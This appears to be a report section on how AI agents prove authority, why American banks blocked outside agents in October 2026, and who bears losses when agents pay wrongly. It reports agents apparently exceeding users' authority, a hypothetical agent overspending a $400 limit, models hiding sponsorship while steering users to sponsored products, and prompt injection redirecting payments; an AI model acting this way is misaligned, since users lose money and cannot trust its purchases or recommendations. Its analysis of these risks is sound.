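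When two agents deal with each other, each needs proof of who the other acts for. If a hospital's agent sends a claim to an insurer's agent, the insurer wants to know that the claim comes from the hospital. The hospital has as much reason to check who is receiving its patient's records.

### What existing protocols prove

No widely known protocol covers the whole chain. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation found that OAuth works well within one organisation, or when a user connects an agent to a service herself, but may fall short when agents work across organisations or keep working after the user has gone. The paper also found no popular protocol for an agent that serves a whole team, whose members may have different permissions.

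Ibrahim and Li add that an OAuth token's contents stay fixed once a server has issued it, and that each agent that passes work on needs another token nested with the others. They propose checking the conditions of a grant at every request. For instance, an employee could let an agent read her mail only while the agent is running inside the company's network. For these checks, the service needs an up-to-date record of who has delegated what to whom. One company can keep such a record for its own agents, but two providers would first have to agree on who keeps it.

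*OAuth token exchange*, a standard since 2020, lets a program trade one token for another, perhaps with a smaller scope or for a different service. The new token can name both the user and the agent acting for her, but the standard doesn't require its scope to be smaller. Under the standard, services are to base their decision on the current agent and treat any earlier ones in the chain as background information.

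MCP and A2A deal mainly with connections. Under A2A, an agent publishes a description of its skills and how others should sign in. The agent's operator decides what they may do once signed in.

Google and Visa have schemes specifically for purchases. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, the user signs a *mandate* that specifies either one exact purchase or the conditions under which an agent may buy something later. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published the following month, an agent signs its requests so that a shop can recognise it as approved by Visa.

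| Scheme | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Which agent is acting for which user, and with what scope | Whether the scope narrowed at each step |
| MCP | That a token was meant for this connector | How the connector proves its authority to the service behind it |
| A2A | Which agent is making contact | Whether a user authorised the request |
| Google's payment protocol | That the user signed these terms or this purchase | Whether the agent chose well within the terms |
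| Visa's agent protocol | That Visa recognises the agent | Whether the user wanted this particular item |

Researchers have also reported a replay weakness in Google's scheme. As with the plane ticket, a valid signature doesn't show whether a mandate has already been used, so the systems that accept mandates have to keep track of which ones have been, and this is harder when requests are retried or arrive at the same time. The reported weakness is in the design and isn't evidence that anyone has lost money through it.

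Standards bodies are working on parts of the problem. NIST, the American standards institute, started an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026 and asked for comments on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, set up a working group on how automated visitors can use a signature to identify themselves to websites. The OpenID Foundation's community group on identity management for AI collaborated on South's white paper.

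That paper warned that each company might develop its own system of agent identity, so that services would have to support many systems, each with different risks. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy, which would tell a company when a personal agent is acting for a customer, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). A bank that received this signal wouldn't have to guess who is logging in, but it still wouldn't know what the customer has allowed unless the signal also carried a signed grant.

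### Blocking agents, letting them read or letting them act

A service has three main options:

| Choice | What the service needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block agents | A way to recognise them | Disguised agents get in, and some people get locked out by mistake |
| Let agents read only | A separate connection with its own permissions | An agent may pass on what it reads |
| Let identified agents act | Proof of identity and authority, enforceable limits and a fast way to withdraw access | An agent may do the wrong thing within its grant |

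Blocking agents is the quickest policy to announce, but it works only if the service can detect them. If a service refuses every agent that identifies itself, a provider also has a reason to make its agent look like a person. South and colleagues suggest that websites could instead direct agents to a separate entry point using robots.txt, the file in which sites already publish requests to automated visitors. The file is only a guide, so a badly behaved agent could ignore it.

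A separate connection works well for reading account data. Plaid supplies bank data to ChatGPT, Claude, Muse and other assistants, and The Paypers reports that this access is read-only and uses connections the banks have approved. The assistant never gets the customer's bank password. In many cases, though, customers give that password to Plaid, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026).

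A few financial companies already let agents act. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Robinhood, an investment app, keeps the money an agent can use in an isolated account, sets limits and includes a switch that shuts the agent off. The customer carries the risk. Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* reports that some smaller banks are also giving agents access to accounts, while the largest banks restrict agents.

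A company that admits agents needs to prepare for customers who want one removed. National Law Review advises banks to have staff record the agent's name and provider, and to be able to replace credentials and reset registered devices on request. If the bank knows only that "the customer" logged in, it can't block the agent without blocking the customer's own access.

### The American banks in October 2026

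The banks' restrictions became public over about ten days. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, discussed outside agents on a call with investors on 13 October, and other banks and brokers followed that week. On 22 October, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that unvetted agents were accessing American bank accounts. Some later headlines went well beyond the evidence by making this sound like a wave of break-ins.

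#### What the companies confirmed

JPMorgan Chase CEO Jamie Dimon said the bank would not let in just any outside agent because it was too risky for clients and the bank. According to National Law Review, he named Muse and Instinct, and a spokeswoman confirmed that third parties may not obtain customers' credentials and log in for them. Agents can still get balances through providers such as Plaid, but they can't pay bills or move money.

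Citigroup said it doesn't permit outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms. It allows limited read access through approved providers.

Rick Wurster, chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab, said that the company was blocking agents that try to log in for clients. Schwab is developing an MCP connection that would let an outside assistant retrieve balances and investment research but not move money, according to *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026). MCP doesn't make a connection read-only by itself, so Schwab has to set that limit.

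The Financial Times reported that Bank of America was restricting AI agents' access. The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC on 14 October that it was working with AI providers to ensure that a person authorises money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

The report that Morgan Stanley blocks outside AI agents comes from unnamed sources. A spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

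**Wells Fargo's** new terms, effective 24 November, allow customers to use agents at their own risk and let the bank limit or end an agent's access at any time. National Law Review's article at one point gives the number of outright blocks as four, but its list shows three, with Wells Fargo as the exception.

The only figures also come from Wurster, who said that Schwab was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. National Law Review interprets this as 10 to 20 attempts a week, while PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports dozens. Either number is small for a company that looks after $13.3 trillion of clients' assets. Wurster called it "not many", according to Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*, and thought that people weren't using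 agents that way for their finances. However, his figures could include only the attempts that Schwab detected.

#### What unnamed sources said

Sources told Axios that some agents had contacted banks' call centres or appeared to act independently of the customer, according to Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts*. A senior bank official also told Axios that banks had trouble telling agents apart and determining whether an agent was following instructions.

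Madison Mills, who wrote the Axios report, later told CBS News (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*) that many cases would involve customers who had given an agent their username or password, against the bank's terms. In others, Axios found evidence of what "appeared to look like" agents doing things the customer had not authorised. In one example, an agent called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. Mills said the agents weren't hacking accounts or emptying them.

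Reuters also relied on unnamed sources, but they confirmed less. Two people told Reuters that major banks were blocking agents from customers' accounts, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. IBTimes UK attributes the claim that agents exceeded their users' instructions to Axios alone. A banking industry source told Reuters that banks usually spot and block agents that use customers' logins, but cautioned against automatically calling such use unauthorised if the customer had shared the login voluntarily.

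That caution points to two meanings of "unauthorised". An agent may lack the bank's permission while doing exactly what its user asked, or it may have gone beyond what its user asked. The reports give good evidence that agents lacked the bank's permission, but little that they exceeded their users' instructions. A bank can see the login and the payment but usually not the conversation in which the customer instructed the agent. Even a customer's denial wouldn't settle the matter, because customers can misremember what they allowed, as Matt Robb did with his "always allow" setting, so the bank would need the provider's records too.

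Neither the Axios nor the Reuters report established that any customer had lost money. The episode confirms that agents were logging in to bank accounts with customers' passwords. Theft or large mistaken transfers by such agents are plausible but have not yet been seen.

### Whether the banks are right to block agents

The banks have a strong case against agents logging in with a customer's password, which gives an agent her full access under her name. National Law Review points out that such logins also defeat multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity and is meant to establish that the customer herself is present. A criminal could pose as a popular agent to collect passwords, and a bank used to such logins would find it harder to notice a theft.

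Wurster also noted that a customer may ask an assistant to review her finances without expecting it to move money, but her password lets it do both. If the assistant then makes a transfer, the bank has to deal with her complaint, and it is unsettled who would bear the loss. Banks can reasonably refuse this risk because they can neither measure nor limit it.

Opponents of blocking agents say the account belongs to the customer. TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue* objects to banks deciding which services their customers may use, though its writer would want an agent to ask him before every transaction. A block also stops harmless jobs, such as paying a regular bill on time. In Perplexity's dispute with Amazon, Perplexity's users similarly claimed the right to choose their own shopping assistant.

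David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that customers who share credentials with Muse or Grok Bot may be breaking their bank's terms but that this is in no way a cyberattack. He wanted banks to support agents that customers have authorised. CBS News reports that he also suggested banks could limit these agents to read-only access, and called full access with a customer's credentials "a different risk category". JPMorgan and Citi already allow read-only access, so his position is closer to theirs than his criticism of the Axios report makes it seem.

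#### The banks' interest in keeping deposits

Banks also have money at stake, because they fund loans with cheap deposits from checking accounts. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, warned in September of an "agentic bank run", in which assistants continually compare interest rates and move their users' cash to wherever it earns most. Checking accounts paid about 0.1% on average, while some online accounts paid between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, a user would earn about $10 a year at the average checking rate and $330 to $500 in those online accounts.

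National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. If the whole cost came from the difference in interest rates, customers would have to move roughly $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, or banks would have to pay the higher rates to keep that money. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the fear of such an exodus "completely overdone". He pointed out that customers have long been able to find a better rate online and move their money themselves.

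Scharf's point is good evidence about people, who mostly haven't bothered, but weaker evidence about software that can check rates every day with no effort from its user. He also has an interest in reassuring investors that his bank's deposits are safe.

The banks' own products make a competitive motive harder to dismiss. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building a tool called Smart Cash to sweep money between accounts, while Schwab is introducing its own assistant, Charley. These companies evidently don't object to all automation of their customers' finances. A bank can supervise its own tool much better than another company's, so this doesn't prove that the security argument is a pretext. However, the rule shields the bank from competitors as well as protecting customers.

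The two motives would lead to different policies once agents can prove their authority. A bank concerned only with security should be willing to admit an agent that identifies itself, carries a signed grant and stays below a limit that the bank enforces. The British pizza trial showed that a bank can enforce such a limit, at least for one shop's agent. A bank that still refused would need a reason other than the danger of shared passwords. In October 2026, American banks had no common standard for checking such grants, so letting agents read account data but not make payments was defensible.

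Read-only access also preserves some of the customer's freedom. An agent can tell her that she would earn $320 more at another bank, and she can transfer the money herself. She loses the convenience of automatic transfers while she sleeps, but those transfers are what worry the banks.

#### The unfinished rule on customers' data

American law may eventually determine how much choice banks must offer. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule under Section 1033 of a federal financial reform law. The rule required banks to share customers' data free of charge with third parties the customers authorise, and was meant to move the industry away from shared passwords. Banking groups sued the same day, and a federal court stopped the Bureau from enforcing the rule. The first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect.

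The regulator is reconsidering the rule and sent a new proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. National Law Review's list of open issues includes whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised representative. If an agent's provider counts as one, banks might have to give its agent a proper connection. If banks may also charge what they like for that connection, it could be too expensive for a small provider.

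The rule concerns access to data, so even a favourable version might not give agents a right to make payments. National Law Review expects the rule and the card networks' standards for agent purchases to shape what agents may do as much as the banks' customer agreements do. Bank executives have brought up the growth of agent payments with the Federal Reserve, and regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions.

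## Finding out what happened and who bears the loss

Suppose a teacher in Chicago tells her agent to buy a desk for "no more than $400 all in" and gives it her debit card details. The agent passes the job and the card details to another company's shopping agent, with the note "maximum price $400". The shopping agent finds a desk for $380, adds $60 for delivery and $100 for a five-year warranty, and pays $540. After the desk arrives, the teacher notices the charge and disputes it.

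She is $140 over her limit. Before anyone can decide who should pay, somebody has to find out where the limit got lost.

### Five records of one purchase

| Party | What its record contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher | Her instruction, and a message that the desk is on its way | Everything in between |
| The first agent's provider | Her words, its agent's note to the second agent, and the reply | The shop's pages and the final basket |
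| The second agent's provider | The note, the pages its agent read, and the items it chose | Her words |
| The shop | The items, the total, the delivery address and the time | Her limit, and perhaps whether an agent placed the order |
| The bank | The card, the shop, the total and the time | The items, her limit and both agents |

The first provider can see that its agent left out "all in", but not that this cost anyone money. The second provider can see the $540, but the desk itself cost less than the maximum price in the note. The bank sees an ordinary card payment to a furniture shop.

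Even someone with all five records would have to match them by time and amount. Four entries would join them into one account:

- a task number that both agents, the shop and the bank copy into their records
- the name of each agent, and of the person or company it acts for
- the limit in the teacher's own words, which each agent passes on unchanged
- the full basket and total, which the second agent sends back before it pays

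A signed grant could preserve the limit, but only if it stated that the $400 was a total.

Card networks already require some of this. According to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), Visa's rules of 24 October require agent platforms to obtain the cardholder's consent, keep to her criteria, and make an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Chargeflow sells shops a service for fighting payment disputes, so it has an interest in the subject. A TinyFish newsletter points out that such records show what was processed but not the reasoning behind it. They would show the $540, but perhaps not why the second agent treated a warranty as within its instructions.

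The teacher should therefore save her chat with the agent and the order confirmation as soon as she notices the charge, and ask both providers to keep their logs. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that audit trails show what really happened, Chargeflow reports. He also warned companies against using agents to avoid blame.

### The broken attribution chain

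Reid and colleagues call this problem a *broken attribution chain*. It occurs when agents from different organisations interact and nobody can join the organisations' records to reconstruct what happened. They list three remedies:

- *A shared identity system* links each agent to a person or organisation that any other party can verify.
- *A shared log* lets every participant check that nobody has altered it.
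- *Signed records* commit each participant to its own account of what its agents did.

A signature prevents a provider from later replacing its account with a different one, but it doesn't prove that the account is true. If the second provider signed a false record saying that its agent had bought only a desk, anyone could compare that record with the shop's order.

These remedies need an organisation that can impose them on everyone involved. A marketplace can require them of its members, but the teacher's two providers, her bank and the shop don't all belong to the same one. A card network comes closest, since it already has rules for banks, shops and agent platforms.

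Even a complete log may not identify a single culprit. The first agent dropped two words, the second added a warranty, and the shop may have had the warranty selected by default. Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation*, where harm results from several steps that each look reasonable. The log would at least give the companies the same facts to work from in a dispute.

### Unsanctioned transactions

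Reid and colleagues use the term *unsanctioned transaction* for a deal that an agent makes with another organisation without its user's authority. This can happen because the agent checked its authority too early, as in their example of the server hardware, or because two agents understand the same wording differently. The teacher meant "$400" to include delivery and extras, but the second agent took it as the price of the desk.

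They suggest four controls, all of which could have helped her:

| Control | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| A person reviews important actions | The agent would have asked her before paying $540 |
| The agents share definitions | "Maximum price" would have meant the total |
| Both agents confirm the terms before committing | Software could have compared $400 with $540 |
| The deal becomes final only after a delay | She could have cancelled |

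Confirming the terms is the most promising of these for small purchases, because a program can compare two totals on every purchase. The first agent would also have to keep the limit as a total, or both agents could confirm the same mistake. Review by a person slows the process, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge, and people often approve requests they should refuse. A delay helps only if the user hears about the purchase in time and the shop holds the desk for her until then.

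For disputes that these controls don't prevent, they recommend a shared agreement that names in advance the arbitrators, the evidence that counts and the cancellation period. Without such an agreement, the teacher has to rely on general law.

### The law in the United States

Regulation E covers debit cards, prepaid accounts and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on it.

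#### Whether the payment was unauthorised

Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), a transfer is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

1. A person other than the customer initiated it.
2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The customer received no benefit from it.

The teacher has trouble meeting each of the three conditions. She asked for a desk, so the agents had some authority, and she now has the desk, which is arguably a benefit. The first condition depends on who initiated the payment. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, but the company that runs it is an organisation.

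If the provider counts as the person who made the payment, and the customer gave the provider her "access device" (a card, code or other means of getting into the account), the transfer generally isn't unauthorised. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the customer gave. The customer is "fully liable" for the transfers until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make them.

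A court could also regard the agent as her tool, much as the Ninth Circuit reasoned that Perplexity's user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon. She would then have initiated the payment herself, so it couldn't be unauthorised. That ruling concerned a different law, but a theory that gives users the right to send agents may also make them liable for the agents' payments.

The outcome changes if a thief is involved:

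| What happened | Position under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| A thief hacks the provider, takes the card details and uses them | Unauthorised, so the limits on her loss apply |
| A fake agent tricks her into handing over her card details and uses them | Unauthorised, because the thief obtained them by fraud |
| The provider she gave the card to exceeds her limit | She probably bears the loss until she notifies the bank |
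| A second provider, which received the card from the first, exceeds her limit | Unclear |
| A prompt injection makes her own agent pay a stranger | Unclear |

In the fourth case, she could argue that she never gave the second provider her card. Her bank could reply that she had authorised the first provider to buy a desk, and that the first provider had merely used the second as a helper. She would have a stronger claim if the helper had bought something for itself.

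In the last case, the stranger never obtains the card. If the stranger counts as having initiated the payment, it looks like theft and the user's loss is limited. If the agent's provider counts as having initiated it, the user may bear the whole loss under the rule about handing over a credential, even though a criminal caused it.

#### How much of the loss she bears

If a transfer is unauthorised, her share of the loss depends mainly on how quickly she reports it. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits her loss to $50 if she notifies the bank within two business days of learning that her card or code is lost or stolen, and to $500 if she takes longer. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it, there is no limit on her loss from later transfers that a report would have prevented.

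If *a* is the amount taken before the two days are up, and *b* the amount taken afterwards that an earlier report would have prevented, then, as long as she meets the 60-day deadline, she loses at most

min($500, min($50, *a*) + *b*).

In an example from the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, a customer learns on Monday that a thief has her card but doesn't report it until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she bears $500. If he takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she bears $150, because only $50 of Tuesday's $600 counts.

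Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, so a customer who writes her PIN on her card and loses it keeps the same protection as anyone else. But a customer who deliberately gives her card to a reputable agent may bear everything the agent spends beyond her instructions, even if she took more care than the first customer.

Disconnecting the agent in its own settings may not be enough, because the commentary refers to notice to the bank. She should tell the bank that the provider is no longer authorized to make payments, and ask for a new card number if the provider has her current one.

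#### What the bank has to investigate

When the teacher reports an error, the bank must investigate promptly and can't make her file a police report first. Under the CFPB's answers, the investigation must be reasonable and include the bank's own relevant records. Those records contain the shop and the $540 but not her instruction, so her saved chat may be the best evidence of the limit.

Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), an American law firm, warns banks that they may unwittingly take on the losses from agents' mistakes. Regulation E's list of errors also includes an "incorrect" transfer, which a customer might claim if her agent pays too much. That argument seems difficult in the teacher's case, because the bank transferred exactly what the shop charged. An article on Mondaq predicts many disputes in which the customer calls a purchase unauthorised but the bank and the shop consider it valid.

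Banks' fear of paying for agents' mistakes and the commentary's warning to customers can't both describe the usual outcome. Under the current wording, the customer has more reason to worry than the bank if she handed over her card and no thief was involved. But the CFPB wrote its commentary about people, and Chargeflow found no CFPB guidance on agents as of November 2026. In a white paper, the Consumer Bankers Association also says it is uncertain how existing consumer protections apply to agents' payments. When the association announced the paper, it stressed that it did not call for immediate new regulation.

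Credit cards fall under a separate rule, Regulation Z. Chargeflow explains that the rule limits a customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but that use with "implied or apparent authority" counts as authorised. A shop could argue that an agent with the teacher's card details and address appeared to have her authority. Nobody has settled whether that argument works for software.

American officials have discussed the problem more than how to solve it. In September, Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, listed liability among the open problems with shopping by AI agents. Ferguson thought it was not the time for new laws on agents.

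### The law in the United Kingdom

Suppose the teacher lives in Leeds instead, and the amounts are in pounds. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the way she and her payment provider had agreed. Chargeflow adds that another person may start the payment for her, so her agent doesn't have to be the legal payer. If the payment was unauthorised, the payment provider usually bears the loss unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

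This may give her a better chance than American law does. She could argue that she had consented to no more than £400. Her bank could answer that she gave her consent through the card details and that nobody told it about a limit. The bank might also call giving a card to an agent gross negligence, an argument that Regulation E would not allow. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons sees the core issue as deciding when an agent's payment exceeds the payer's authority, including when a hallucination caused the payment.

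The rules may change. In its payments priorities of 25 March 2026, the FCA said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments", Payment Expert (2026) reports. In July, the government consulted on whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability should change. In its plan for AI in financial services, the government describes uncertainty about these points as a material barrier to adoption, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published a response by 16 November.

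#### Card protection

Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company liable, along with the seller, for purchases between £100 and £30,000 if the seller breaks the contract or misdescribes the goods. Media Drum World reports that the consumer organisation Which? doesn't yet know whether this protection, or the card networks' refund procedure, would apply to purchases through an AI platform. Which? still advises paying by credit card where possible.

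Even if Section 75 applies, it may not help the teacher. The shop delivered the desk and warranty the agent ordered, so it seems to have kept its contract. Section 75 would be more useful if the desk had arrived broken.

#### The competition authority and Muse

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Agentic AI and Consumers* in March 2026. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes it as confirming that existing consumer law applies to purchases through agents. According to Which?'s summary, quoted by Media Drum World, a retailer is responsible for its own agent even if another company built it. If the shop's sales agent had falsely claimed that the warranty was compulsory, the shop couldn't simply blame its supplier. The guidance doesn't directly settle what happens when a customer's own agent misreads her instructions.

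According to Media Drum World, WIRED reports that the CMA made Meta change its terms to promise "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse in the UK. In the same terms, Meta warns that Muse's output can be inaccurate and that Muse may not complete actions as intended. A customer would therefore probably have to show that Meta had been careless, since a wrong purchase alone might not prove it. She would again need Meta's logs, or at least evidence that Muse had made the same mistake before.

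The teacher's case would be weaker if she had approved the £540 on her screen. Media Drum World points out that someone who approves a wrong order may find it harder to argue that the mistake wasn't theirs.

### The law in the European Union

No EU law in force was written specifically for purchases by agents. The AI Act requires providers to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include shopping agents. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that includes an article on agents that make contracts for consumers. Chargeflow summarises that article.

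When a consumer first uses such an agent, she would choose whether it must get her confirmation for every contract, only for some, such as those above a certain price, or for none. If the provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, it would have to disclose this and get her confirmation whichever setting she chose. Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

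A confirmation screen with the full price could have prevented the teacher's problem. If the agent had ignored her setting, she would also have good evidence against its provider. But the proposal leaves the validity of contracts to national law and doesn't cover financial services, so it wouldn't by itself determine whether she, a provider or the bank bears the extra €140.

### What the contracts promise

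Meta most clearly promises compensation. According to Cybernews, it offers free coverage of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss, price drops and other issues with Muse's purchases. The named causes don't include an agent's misunderstanding. "Other issues" might include an unwanted warranty, but a user can't count on that unless the policy's list of covered events and exclusions confirms it.

The dog insurance that Muse reportedly bought cost $888 a month, so two payments would have exceeded the $1,000 limit. Purchase cover also doesn't help someone whose agent gives away her address.

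American Express included protection for purchases by agents in a programme it launched in April 2026, according to The Payments Association. Other companies' terms put more of the risk on the customer:

| Company | What it says or requires | What it could mean for the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Its terms hold users responsible for what Muse does, though its purchase cover may pay some claims | She would need a covered cause |
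| OpenAI | Users of its new wallet approve each payment with a check such as Face ID | The approval would be strong evidence against her |
| Visa | The cardholder is responsible for an agent payment provider's actions | The shop could cite this rule |
| JPMorgan | Customers who authorise outside agents risk a transfer of liability | The bank may refuse to refund her |
| Wells Fargo | Customers use agents at their own risk | The bank may refuse to refund her |

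The wallet and Visa entries come from Chargeflow, and JPMorgan's warning comes from The Paypers (2026). Business Today reports that both banks are updating their customer agreements to clarify liability.

In the United States, these terms can't make a customer pay more for an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows, according to the CFPB's commentary. Nor can card network rules, such as Visa's rules on stolen debit cards, where they are less protective than the regulation. The warnings therefore matter most for payments that the law already treats as authorised, which may include many mistaken payments by agents.

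### Whether agents should owe their users loyalty

A human broker who bought the desk for the teacher would have duties beyond the terms of a contract. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, sets out the American law on people who act for others. They must put the client's interests first, make no secret profit, disclose what the client would want to know, take proper care and follow the client's lawful instructions. Lawyers call these *fiduciary duties*. If the broker had taken a hidden commission on the warranty, a court could make him give it up.

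There is a good argument for expecting the same from an agent's provider. A user delegates because she doesn't want to supervise each step, so she can't easily notice when the agent serves somebody else. Jack Balkin proposed in 2015 that technology companies holding people's data should have duties like a financial adviser's, and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later argued for a duty of loyalty. Critics, including Lina Khan and David Pozen, argued that such duties fit platforms badly. A social network serves many users with conflicting interests, and they rarely ask it to carry out a task. The teacher did ask her agent to carry out a task, so this objection is weaker in her case.

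#### Why agents may not be ready

Cheong and colleagues accept that agents resemble human representatives more than earlier software did, but give three reasons why the law can't simply treat them as such.

The first reason is that the law assumes one client and one representative, but several companies shape an AI agent's behaviour, including those that train the model, host it and build the product around it. The teacher probably has no contract with most of them, including the second agent's provider.

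They also argue that agents can't fulfil the duties, because an agent can't reliably explain why it acted, has no professional standard of care to meet, and may obey strangers. On loyalty, they cite a test in which Wu and colleagues had 23 language models recommend products. Most favoured sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship, and models promoted payday loans when their standing instructions told them to. The test shows that a provider can make a model disloyal without making it lie outright, but it doesn't show how many providers do this.

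Penalties don't deter software, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. It is also hard to prove which company in a long chain caused the harm, and the rule that employers are liable for harm their employees cause doesn't fit such a chain well.

#### Putting the duties on the provider

A natural reply is to put the duties on companies instead of software. A provider has money and a reputation, and it can owe its customer loyalty even if its model has no concept of loyalty. This answers the point about deterrence and much of the point about duties. A company can promise not to take hidden commissions, and it can test whether its agent keeps to spending limits. Cheong and colleagues similarly call for rules that spread responsibility across the companies involved, records for verifying what happened, and clearer disclosure of agents' limitations.

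Their first point is harder to answer. If both providers owed the teacher a duty of care, each could still blame the other, and she would need both providers' logs to show which had failed. A law could avoid this by making the provider she chose liable for the whole purchase and letting it recover money from the second provider afterwards. The first provider selected the second and can require it by contract to share its records, whereas the teacher may not know the second provider exists.

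That rule might lead providers to charge more, refuse to work with small companies or ask users to approve more purchases. It would also need to excuse providers for mistakes that the user caused, for example if the teacher had written "about $400" and later claimed to have meant a firm limit. For payments, though, the rule seems better than leaving the loss with the user, because the provider, unlike the user, can prevent an instruction from being dropped again.
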